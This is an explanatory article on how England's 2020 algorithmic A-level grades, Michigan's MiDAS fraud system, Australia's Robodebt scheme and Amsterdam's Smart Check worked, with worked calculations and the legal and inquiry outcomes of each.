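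English pupils take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18. A-level grades run from A* to E, with U for ungraded, and universities use them to choose students. On 18 March 2020 the government announced that it was cancelling that summer's exams. Nearly 275,000 pupils had entered for A levels alone.

Schools instead sent the exam boards two judgements about every pupil in every subject: the grade the teachers thought the pupil would most likely have got, and the pupil's place in a rank order. Ofqual told schools not to share these judgements with pupils or parents, so that nobody could pressure the teachers.

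In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) directed Ofqual, where Collier was chief regulator, to base results on schools' judgements of their pupils, supplemented by other evidence. He also told it to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". These two instructions are compatible only if teachers grade about as strictly as examiners.

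### How generous the teachers were

Teachers were much more generous. The table shows the percentage of A-level entries in England at each grade or above, using figures from Ofqual's August 2020 technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

| | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results, 2019 | 7.7 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 75.5 |
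| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9 | 37.7 | 64.9 | 87.0 |
| Ofqual's calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 78.0 |

The share of entries at A or above changed by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019, but teachers' grades would have raised it by 12.5 points in 2020.

Ofqual had expected something like this. In earlier studies, about half of teachers' estimates matched the grade the pupil went on to get, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. That is defensible for a single pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam, so grades predicted this way tend to be too high overall.

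The same research suggested that teachers ranked their pupils well, with estimates that correlated with actual grades at between 0.76 and 0.85. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every pupil still ranks them correctly. Ofqual therefore decided to keep each school's ranking of its pupils and work out the grades from other evidence.

### The model

Ofqual compared eleven versions of three statistical approaches and chose one it called Direct Centre Performance ("centre" is the exam boards' word for a school or college). The model starts with the distribution of grades that earlier pupils at the same school got in the same subject, using the previous three years for A levels. It then adjusts that distribution if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than the earlier pupils.

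For grade k at school j, the formula is

P_kj = c_kj + r_j × (q_kj − p_kj)

- P_kj is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get grade k or higher.
- c_kj is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got grade k or higher.
- q_kj is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade k or higher if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar GCSE results.
- p_kj is the same calculation for the school's earlier pupils.
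- r_j is the share of pupils with usable GCSE records, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower.

The difference q − p measures how much stronger this year's group looks. Because this subtracts one national prediction from another, a school that usually does better than its pupils' GCSEs suggest keeps that advantage. If few pupils have GCSE records, r is close to zero and the predicted grades depend almost entirely on the school's past results.

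In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7 percent of a school's earlier pupils got an A*. The share predicted from GCSE results was 5.2 percent for those pupils and is 6.5 percent for this year's, and r is 0.89. The predicted share after adjustment is therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9 percent. The school has 35 pupils this year, so the top three in its ranking get an A*.

The rule for turning shares into grades gives a pupil ranked ρ in a group of n the highest grade k for which (ρ − 0.5)/n is no more than P_kj. In the last step, exam boards placed all the country's pupils in the subject on a single scale of invented marks, spacing those with the same grade evenly within each school. They then moved the national cut-off for each grade so that the total matched a national prediction.

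This calculation does not use the teacher's grade. A pupil's own GCSE results affect her grade only through the group's predicted distribution, not through her place in the ranking.

### The best pupil in a class of 20

Suppose Maya is the strongest of 20 pupils taking A-level biology at her school, and her teacher gives her an A*. Of the 60 pupils who took the subject there in the previous three years, 12 got an A and none got an A*. This year's pupils did about as well in their GCSEs as the earlier ones.

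For the A*, c is 0 out of 60 and q − p is zero, so P is zero. Maya is ranked first, so (ρ − 0.5)/n is 0.5/20, or 2.5 percent. An A* requires a predicted share P of at least 2.5 percent, so she gets an A. Her teacher could not have changed this by submitting perfect mock exams, because the formula doesn't use mock results.

The GCSE adjustment would not change Maya's grade even if her GCSE results put her in the top decile of A-level pupils nationally and the pupil who would usually have her place in the class came from the fifth decile. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 36.1 percent of pupils in the top decile get an A*, compared with 0.5 percent in the fifth. The difference of 35.6 points, spread over 20 pupils, raises the class's predicted share of A*s to about 1.8 percent. This is below the 2.5 percent needed for an A*, so Maya still gets an A.

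A different class size wouldn't help her either. In a group of n pupils, one such pupil adds at most 0.356/n to the predicted share of A*s, but the top-ranked pupil needs that share to reach 0.5/n to get one. A school with no A* on record needs two exceptional pupils in the same year for one of them to get the grade.

Maya could now get an A* only through the national step. If too few pupils nationally had reached an A*, exam boards would have lowered the cut-off from 600. Without the GCSE adjustment, Maya's invented mark is 587.5, so the cut-off would have to fall by 12.5 marks. With the adjustment, her mark is about 597, so it would have to fall by only about 3. Nothing Maya has done affects whether it falls, which depends on how many pupils in other schools are above it.

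The same rule applies at the bottom of the ranking. The last of 20 pupils gets a U (ungraded) whenever the predicted share of pupils at grade E or above is below 97.5 percent. In Ofqual's example, the pupil ranked last of 35 gets a U because a few of the school's earlier pupils received one.

Improving schools had a related complaint. Ofqual considered projecting each school's recent trend forward but decided against it, citing evidence that only 0.8 percent of schools had improved their GCSE results by more than the national change in both 2015 and 2016. A trend is therefore a poor guide for most schools, but schools that really had improved still lost out.

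### Small classes

A school's past results are a weak guide when they come from only a handful of pupils, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small groups. It measured group size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the earlier years, which is 1/(0.5/n_now + 0.5/n_past). When this mean was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model combined teachers' grades with past results, giving the teachers' grades less weight as the mean rose. Above 15, it did not use the teachers' grades.

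If a school enters the same number of pupils every year, this measure is one and a half times the yearly entry. At such a school, groups of up to three therefore got their teachers' grades, groups of four to nine got a blend, and groups of ten or more got the model's grades alone. The measure for Maya's class is 30, twice the level at which teachers' grades were no longer used.

Teachers graded generously, so the exemption for small groups helped pupils, and it helped more in some subjects than in others. In music, 69 percent of schools had groups small enough for teachers' grades to stand, and the national share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points on 2019. In German, 70 percent of schools had such groups, and the share rose by 13.3 points. In mathematics, 9 percent did, and the share rose by 0.8 points.

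Ofqual could have kept national results level by lowering grades in larger groups to offset generous grading elsewhere. It refused because this would have penalised pupils in those groups for other schools' generosity, so national results rose slightly. Pupils in larger groups were still at a disadvantage because they were competing for university places with pupils whose grades had not been cut.

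The percentage of A-level grades at A or above at each main type of school shows who probably benefited.

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, calculated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

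Independent schools gained the most points, most likely because their classes are smaller. These figures can't confirm that, because they don't separate small groups from large ones, and Ofqual's report notes that changes in who enters also affect results from year to year. In relative terms, independent schools gained only slightly more than comprehensives, about 11 percent compared with about 10 percent. The colleges did badly on either measure, with a relative rise of 1.5 percent. They often teach large groups, so they would have benefited little from the exemption.

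### What Ofqual's tests could show

Across all schools, the calculated grade was lower than the teacher's for 39.1 percent of A-level entries, or about 280,000 grades. It was the same for 58.7 percent and higher for 2.2 percent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but around 25,000 fell by two or more.

Nobody can check whether the model was wrong to lower the grade a teacher gave in 2020, because no pupil sat the exam. The bail studies lacked outcomes only for the defendants whom judges had jailed. Ofqual therefore tested the model on 2019, predicting that year's grades from earlier data and comparing the predictions with the actual grades.

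In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 percent of pupils. Ofqual left schools with fewer than ten entries out of this calculation. At GCSE, which has more grades and had less past data for the test, 12 of 22 subjects exceeded 90 percent. English and mathematics reached at least 99 percent.

"Within one grade" is a lenient standard, though. Giving every A-level pupil a B in 2019 would have put about 68 percent of them within one grade of their actual result. The model clearly did better than that, but a pupil wrongly given a B could still lose a university place that required an A.

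The tests also used more accurate rankings of pupils than the model had in 2020. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked the pupils in each school by their actual exam marks, which guaranteed the correct order. In 2020 teachers ranked the pupils, which they do well but not perfectly, so the model was probably less accurate that year than the tests suggest. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings.

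Ofqual defended the model's accuracy figures by comparing them with ordinary marking. Examiners disagree, and the chance that a pupil's grade matches the one a senior examiner would have given is in a similar range to the model's chance of predicting the exact grade. It is fair to judge the model against real exams rather than perfection. But marking errors can affect any pupil, while the model's errors fell more predictably on strong pupils at schools with weak results, and weaker pupils at successful schools were more likely to gain.

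Ofqual checked for unfairness between groups. It found that a school's social and ethnic make-up had very little effect on how accurate the predictions were, and that the errors were not consistently too high or too low. In A-level biology, the predictions were less accurate at schools with weaker past results, but Ofqual did not count this as a disadvantage because the errors there went in both directions. That answers the charge that such schools lose on average, but it is little help to a pupil whose one biology grade is too low, since another pupil's overly high grade doesn't make up for it.

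### Appeals and the withdrawal

A pupil in Maya's position had few grounds for appeal. Williamson had asked for an appeals process "focused on whether the process used the right data and was correctly applied", and in Maya's case the school's past results were recorded correctly and the arithmetic was right. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then most university courses would have started.

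Outsiders also had little chance to find the problem in advance. Ofqual had published a film and a factsheet about the approach, but its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explained that it would release the precise details only on results day, because otherwise some schools could have worked out their results early. This reason was sensible, but it meant that the approach had only one full trial on real pupils.

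The 2020 formula was simple enough to check with a calculator. Pupils could see exactly how the model had reached a grade, but they had no way to put forward evidence about themselves. Ofqual's current chief regulator raised a different problem in January 2026, questioning how anyone could review a contested grade if an "impenetrable black box" had marked the exam (Patel, 2026, *Ofqual boss quizzed on resit ‘treadmill’ and AI anxiety*).

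On 13 August 2020 ministers still defended the model. The Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* of that date described the grades as standardised so that pupils were treated consistently across schools and national results stayed broadly in line with earlier years. Within days the government and Ofqual stopped relying on the calculated grades alone. Pupils received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to the *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

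Withdrawing the calculated grades also removed the national constraint on results. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, Stacey (2020) reported for Ofqual that the share of A levels at A or A* had risen by 13 percentage points, and the share of GCSEs at grade 4 or above by 9 points.

### Were the teachers' grades better?

For Maya they plainly were, if her teacher was right about her. For pupils as a whole it is much harder to say.

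The best argument for adjusting teachers' grades is fairness between pupils at different schools, not control of national totals. Schools had no shared grading standard, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers in one, so some schools graded more strictly than others. If everyone gets the teacher's grade, a pupil at a strict school can lose a university place to an equally good pupil at a generous one, and neither can tell. Using past results corrects for these differences crudely, whereas the "whichever was higher" rule mostly left them in place.

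The 2020 grades also disadvantaged pupils who had taken their exams in 2019, because they had to compete for jobs and places with people who had been graded more generously. Ofqual then planned for the 2021 results to resemble those of 2020, so that the next year group would not be at a disadvantage.

Ofqual, however, thought that giving a pupil too low a grade did more serious harm than giving one too high, since the purpose of grades was to let pupils move on. This is reasonable up to a point, but places on popular courses are limited, so giving one pupil an undeserved A may deprive another of a place.

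Nobody tested the two methods against each other on equal terms. Ofqual pointed out that it could not test an approach based on teachers' 2020 grades, because teachers had not produced grades in the same way in any earlier year. About half of teachers' old estimates were exactly right, but those teachers knew that an exam would follow. Degree results could give a partial check on the 2020 pupils, but only for those admitted to university, and a good degree doesn't show what a pupil would have scored in a biology exam three years earlier.

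### A national total and a fair grade

Ofqual wanted a distribution of grades that universities and employers would believe, and the right grade for each pupil. Exams serve both aims because they collect fresh evidence about every pupil and measure it against one standard. Without exams, a believable distribution can still give individual pupils the wrong grades.

Suppose two schools each have 20 pupils, and in a normal year 2 pupils at each get an A*. This year 4 pupils at the first school deserve one and nobody at the second does. If the pupils' GCSE results don't reflect this difference, the model awards two at each school. Two of the four pupils who deserved an A* miss it, and two pupils at the second school get one they didn't earn. The total is still four, so the error wouldn't show up in the national figures.

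Making grades match a distribution can also make individual grades less accurate, even if the distribution is correct. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60 percent chance of a B and a 40 percent chance of a C, and nothing distinguishes them. A teacher who gives each pupil the most likely grade awards ten Bs, of which six are correct on average. The exam would have produced about six Bs and four Cs. To match that, someone has to choose four pupils for a C more or less at random, and then an average of 5.2 grades are correct (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4).

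This also means that teachers can produce an unrealistic distribution of grades without being biased or misjudging their pupils. Ofqual asked them for each pupil's most likely grade, and these grades need not add up to the most likely distribution. The results can be too low as well as too high, so this effect doesn't explain the whole 12.5-point rise, and there is good evidence that teachers lean towards optimism.

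The loss in the example shrinks as the ranking becomes more accurate, because the four pupils at the bottom are then the most likely to get a C. Rankings within schools were the strongest evidence Ofqual had, but it lacked a good way to compare Maya with the best pupil at another school, so it relied on earlier pupils' results. Some of the models Ofqual rejected started from each pupil's own GCSE results, but they also used the school's ranking to assign grades, and none did clearly better in testing.

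The calculated grades therefore served the national aim well. The share at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, and much of that increase came from small groups. For a typical pupil in a large group, the calculated grades may also have been more accurate than teachers' grades, though nobody has shown this. But they served unusual pupils badly, and those pupils had the most to gain from someone looking at their work. A few thousand of them could have appealed using mock exams and coursework with little effect on the national results. Raising 7,000 of the 718,000 A-level grades by one grade would change the share at any given grade or above by less than one percentage point.

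## Benefit fraud checks in Michigan, Australia and Amsterdam

England's government abandoned its calculated grades within days, but Michigan let a computer system decide who was guilty of benefit fraud for nearly two years, and Australia demanded repayments calculated from averaged income for more than four. Officials in both places wanted to recover overpaid benefits cheaply. Neither system took into account the harm of accusing someone who had done nothing wrong, and the staff who might have noticed the mistakes often never looked at the cases.

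### How a mismatch in records became a debt

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 crisis and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors had found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

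The agency began using MiDAS on 1 October 2013. A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they saw as too hard on claimants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The staff had some reason to hesitate, because under Michigan law an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by intentionally misleading the agency, and intent is hard to judge from records alone.

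David Lawson, the judge who wrote the opinion, described how MiDAS worked. It first compared the wages employers reported each quarter with the agency's records of when it paid benefits. If a person had both in the same quarter, MiDAS flagged the case as possible fraud. Plenty of honest people had both, such as anyone who worked in January, lost the job in February and collected benefits in March.

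MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire with two questions, which was its only way of judging intent. The first was whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second was why she believed she was entitled to them, with eight possible answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed her claim or reported for her, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if she had answered no to the first question.

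Claimants had 10 days to answer a questionnaire online or 14 days by post. If they didn't reply in time, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud by default. The system used silence as a proxy for intent, although many claimants probably never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, so it sent letters to people who had stopped claiming long before. Claimants who had opted for online letters got a generic email asking them to check their account, with no mention of fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending them to the same address.

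After finding fraud, MiDAS sent out the notices and the bill. The agency reclaimed the benefits, charged interest of 1 percent a month, and added a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was below $500, or four times if it was $500 or more. A $1,000 overpayment therefore became a bill for $5,000 before interest. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. If she neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS requested her tax refund from the federal and state tax authorities, and if that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages. Staff could carry out any of these stages except creating the questionnaire, but the software could also complete them all by itself.

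Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties because she had not answered a questionnaire. She said she hadn't known about it. Lawson noted that somebody had opened her online account 22 times while the questionnaire was there, and that she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails. Deleting them was careless, but hardly evidence that she had lied to the agency the year before. The agency later overturned the finding.

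Replying on time didn't always help. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website within the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before dealing with his protest. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

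MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence. A Detroit Free Press investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records while moving them from its old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported that he quit his job, and the agency accused him of fraud anyway. Another claimant faxed in a form, which went into a filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. Judges hearing appeals noticed such problems in the spring of 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015.

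Better engineering could have fixed the missing records, but the rule about unanswered questionnaires would still have produced false findings.

### What the reviewers reversed

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from the MiDAS period that claimants had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

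| How the agency first decided the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, reviewers overturned 43,928 findings, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

An earlier, better-known figure of 93 percent comes from the first stage of the review, when the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 cases decided by computer (Associated Press, 2017). Writers have since applied it more widely. For example, Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the claimants, gives it in *Automated Stategraft* as the error rate for more than 60,000 findings. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195 in the final review, reviewers reversed only about 74 percent of the rest.

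The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests that investigators prevented many false findings. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because investigators did not receive cases at random and may have received stronger ones. Reviewers also overturned every finding based on a claimant's failure to respond, whether or not the claimant had lied. Such findings were probably more common among cases decided by computer alone.

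It is also unclear how much the investigators did. Staff who made findings themselves could use the same decision rules as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered Pak's old replies and opened the file. About four hours later an automatic process marked the case as decided and closed, but a member of staff swore that she had decided it. The agency once estimated that about 14.8 percent of its findings might count as what an earlier group of plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication", but its final review put 64 percent of the cases in the computer-only group.

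Even the lower reversal rate is very high for findings that an investigator had handled. The agency explained much of it in a May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. By then it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of these reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20 percent. An investigator could do little good by checking a case against the same averaged wages the computer had used.

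Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have to repay $1,000, for instance, but not the $4,000 penalty. The agency had an interest in making its mistakes look smaller. Still, the 85 percent is better read as the share of the computer's fraud findings that the agency could not support than as the share of claimants who had been paid correctly.

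### Where the penalties went

The agency gained more money from finding fraud than from finding an honest mistake. Repaid benefits went back to the trust fund that pays claimants, while penalties and interest went into a separate account. Justia's *2010 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2010) shows that state law set this account aside largely for running the agency, which also decided who had committed fraud.

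The account's balance rose from $3.1 million in 2011 to $154.7 million in 2016, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that state legislators took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

The League says that most of the growth came from money collected through false fraud findings, but the refunds suggest a smaller share. After its reviews, the agency was returning about $20.8 million, or about a seventh of the increase, and some of that came from the trust fund. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers (Gielczyk 2019, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*) and from claimants whose fraud findings stood. The refunds may have missed some people whom the agency wrongly charged, but the League would be right only if they missed a great deal of money.

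An agency that gains from its own mistakes has less reason to look for them, but the growth of the fund doesn't show that officials designed MiDAS to fill it. Legislators had set the fourfold penalty, and by Kohl's account they later cut it to an amount equal to the overpayment. Kohl also reports that the state laid off many staff as the computer took over their work, so fewer people were left who might have noticed the mistakes. The supplier, which had a product to defend, maintained that the system had worked as the state intended.

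### The court cases in Michigan

In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the changes it had made since it switched off automated findings, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agreement covered how the agency would decide cases, but compensation for the harm took much longer.

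Bauserman and others sued the agency in September 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard before losing their property. The two sides then reached a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. According to Carr, it covered about 3,000 claimants, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

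Far more people had received false fraud findings than the 3,000 covered by the settlement. Under a court deadline, claimants had to sue within six months of losing money, so the class could include only people from whom the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). MiDAS had been running for 17 months by then. Someone whose tax refund the agency took in 2014 might not have known that thousands of others were in the same position until it was too late to sue.

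In the federal case that Cahoo had joined, Lawson found strong evidence that MiDAS denied claimants basic due process, but he refused to let them sue as one class because the system had failed them in different ways. An appeal court later ruled for two agency supervisors, so they did not have to pay damages. Sutton (2023), the chief judge, wrote that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated any clearly established law.

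### How averaging invents income

Averaging wages caused many of the false findings in Michigan and was the basis of Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Sam earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 in that fortnight.

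| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Sam earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the average shows | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit Sam received | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | none claimed | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Sam owes nothing, but spreading his $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights makes it look as if he hid $1,000 a fortnight while claiming and owes 13 × $400, or $5,200. The error is to use a yearly total as a proxy for earnings in a particular fortnight, because the benefit depends on what he earned in that fortnight. The income figure and the division are both correct.

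Averaging can also hide real overpayments. Suppose Nina claims benefits all year and conceals her only work, one fortnight that paid $2,000. At that income she was due no benefit for the fortnight, so she was overpaid $600. Averaged over the year, however, her income is about $77 a fortnight, which is below the $200 she may earn without losing any benefit, so the calculation shows no debt.

The average is accurate for people who earn about the same every fortnight, but people usually claim unemployment benefits when their earnings stop or become irregular. The method is therefore least reliable for the people whose records the agencies were checking.

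Michigan asked employers how much a claimant had earned in each week of the quarter. If they didn't answer, MiDAS averaged the quarter's wages over its 13 weeks. Khadija Cole received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency said it had overpaid her $362 in each of those weeks, or $4,706 altogether, and added a penalty of $18,824. Her case shows how the method worked, but she isn't a good example of its victims, because she later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

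Lawson thought an agency could use averaging to decide which cases to investigate, but he objected to a finding of fraud based on the average alone. If the average had been used only to flag Sam's case, someone would have asked for his payslips and settled the case within a few minutes of reading them. That check takes staff time, which both governments were trying to save.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government did not stop raising debts based on averaged income alone until November 2019.

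The department left much of the checking to the people who received its letters. Nicole Hibberd-Smith had started claiming benefits in 2016 after her husband died unexpectedly. She got a letter saying that she owed A$3,000, should act quickly and could face legal action, and asking her to check her income details. She sought help from a legal centre but gave up because the waiting list was so long, and borrowed money to pay. She told her story in SBS's Russian-language report *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*. A recipient who couldn't produce old payslips had little chance of proving the average wrong. Someone who paid without disputing the debt would have looked, in the department's records, like a debtor the scheme had correctly identified.

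Government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. In June 2014, the Department of Human Services described the plan's main features in an internal document that did not mention the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, a separate ministry, asked for legal advice and was told in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the later public inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. Even so, Human Services told its minister, Marise Payne, in January 2015 that the law might need to change. The government went ahead without changing it, and in 2019 the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

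The government had announced the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, expecting to recover about A$1.5 billion. Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless* reports that by November 2019 the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The scheme would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by the debts it raised, because the total combined money that people owed with false debts produced by averaging.

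An agency that looks only at its own accounts may prefer not to check the cases it flags. In an invented example, it flags 100 people for $1,000 each, and 40 of them owe the money. If it bills everyone without checking, the 40 pay, and so do half of the other 60 because they can't prove that the bill is wrong. The agency collects $70,000. If it first checks every case at a cost of $50 each, it bills only the 40 who owe the money and keeps $35,000 after paying for the checks, half as much as it would without checking. But if the $30,000 taken from people who owed nothing is counted as a loss instead of a gain, billing without checking is worth $10,000, while checking first is still worth $35,000.

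Making the agency repay the $30,000 later would not be enough to get it to check, because it would still have $40,000, which is $5,000 more than if it had checked. Checking would save the agency money only if lawsuits, compensation and the work of cancelling debts were likely to cost it more than the checks.

In Australia those costs were large. In August 2022 the government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The chapter on costs in its final report of July 2023 refers to the "unreality" of the savings the government had projected. The commission set those savings against the costs of running the scheme, hiring experts to repair it, holding the inquiries, settling a class action and cancelling the debts based on averaging. The class action settlement was A$112 million, according to SBS. Hibberd-Smith was among the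 people who got nothing from it.

Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method came to be used in a government scheme. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by how little interest anyone had taken in whether the scheme was legal, and by how far public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". Her main finding, quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

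### What Australian investigators found afterwards

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which first declined to investigate but opened an inquiry in April 2025. NACC (2026) announced in March that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during his office's 2017 investigation of the scheme.

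The commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the admissible evidence was too weak, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. In 2017, the government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the investigation's outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

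These findings suggest that a badly chosen calculation is to blame for only part of the case. Lawyers at one ministry identified averaging as a mistake in 2014, and any accountant could have explained why. Advice from another department and investigation by an ombudsman normally guard against such mistakes, but both times a senior official gave false information to the people doing the checking. A better formula would have prevented the false debts, but those officials could still have misled the people checking the next scheme.

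The NACC made no recommendations of its own. It said the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on how departments prepare budgets and respond to the Ombudsman. Progress on openness has been slower. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

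UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, citing the Guardian, reports that the Ombudsman has since criticised an algorithm that sets how much support older people get at home. Assessors enter a person's details but can't change the result themselves, even when they think it is clinically wrong. The Ombudsman called for a law change that would let them correct it. He also found that the responsible department had not carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on making automated decisions transparent.

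### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When Amsterdam's officials designed their own system, they knew of such failures and of several closer to home. According to a Trouw article republished by the Pulitzer Center, Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people by using biased algorithms to look for benefit fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias.

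Amsterdam's Smart Check system examined applications for social assistance. The city trained it on past cases to predict whether an application needed investigating, based on 15 pieces of information. Trouw describes the aim as protecting vulnerable citizens rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

Smart Check's design avoided the worst features of MiDAS and Robodebt. The software could only label an application as worth investigating or not, and an employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the label, according to Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register. It could not find anyone guilty, create a debt or seize money. It also worked on new applications, so a caseworker could ask about something that happened last month instead of six years ago.

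The city also consulted the Participation Council, which represents people who receive benefits. The council raised concerns about bias and personal data and identified variables that could lead to discrimination. Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research website, reports that the developers made changes before the pilot began. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, had advised the city informally for almost two years, but he was astonished to hear in February 2023 that it planned to assess every application with an algorithm (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*).

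Training such a model on past cases brings back the selective labels problem, because a city finds errors mainly in the applications it investigates. If caseworkers investigated one neighbourhood more often than another, the model could learn to treat that neighbourhood as riskier.

Developers can adjust for this by giving some past cases more weight than others until the model wrongly flags the same share of honest applicants in each group. But the shares may not stay equal for new applicants. If the adjusted model wrongly flagged 40 people in each of two equal-sized groups of past applicants, it might still flag 25 in one group and 55 in the other among the next 1,000, because the new applicants differ from earlier ones or because the old records were a poor guide. A city can find that out only by testing the model on new applications and having someone check the results.

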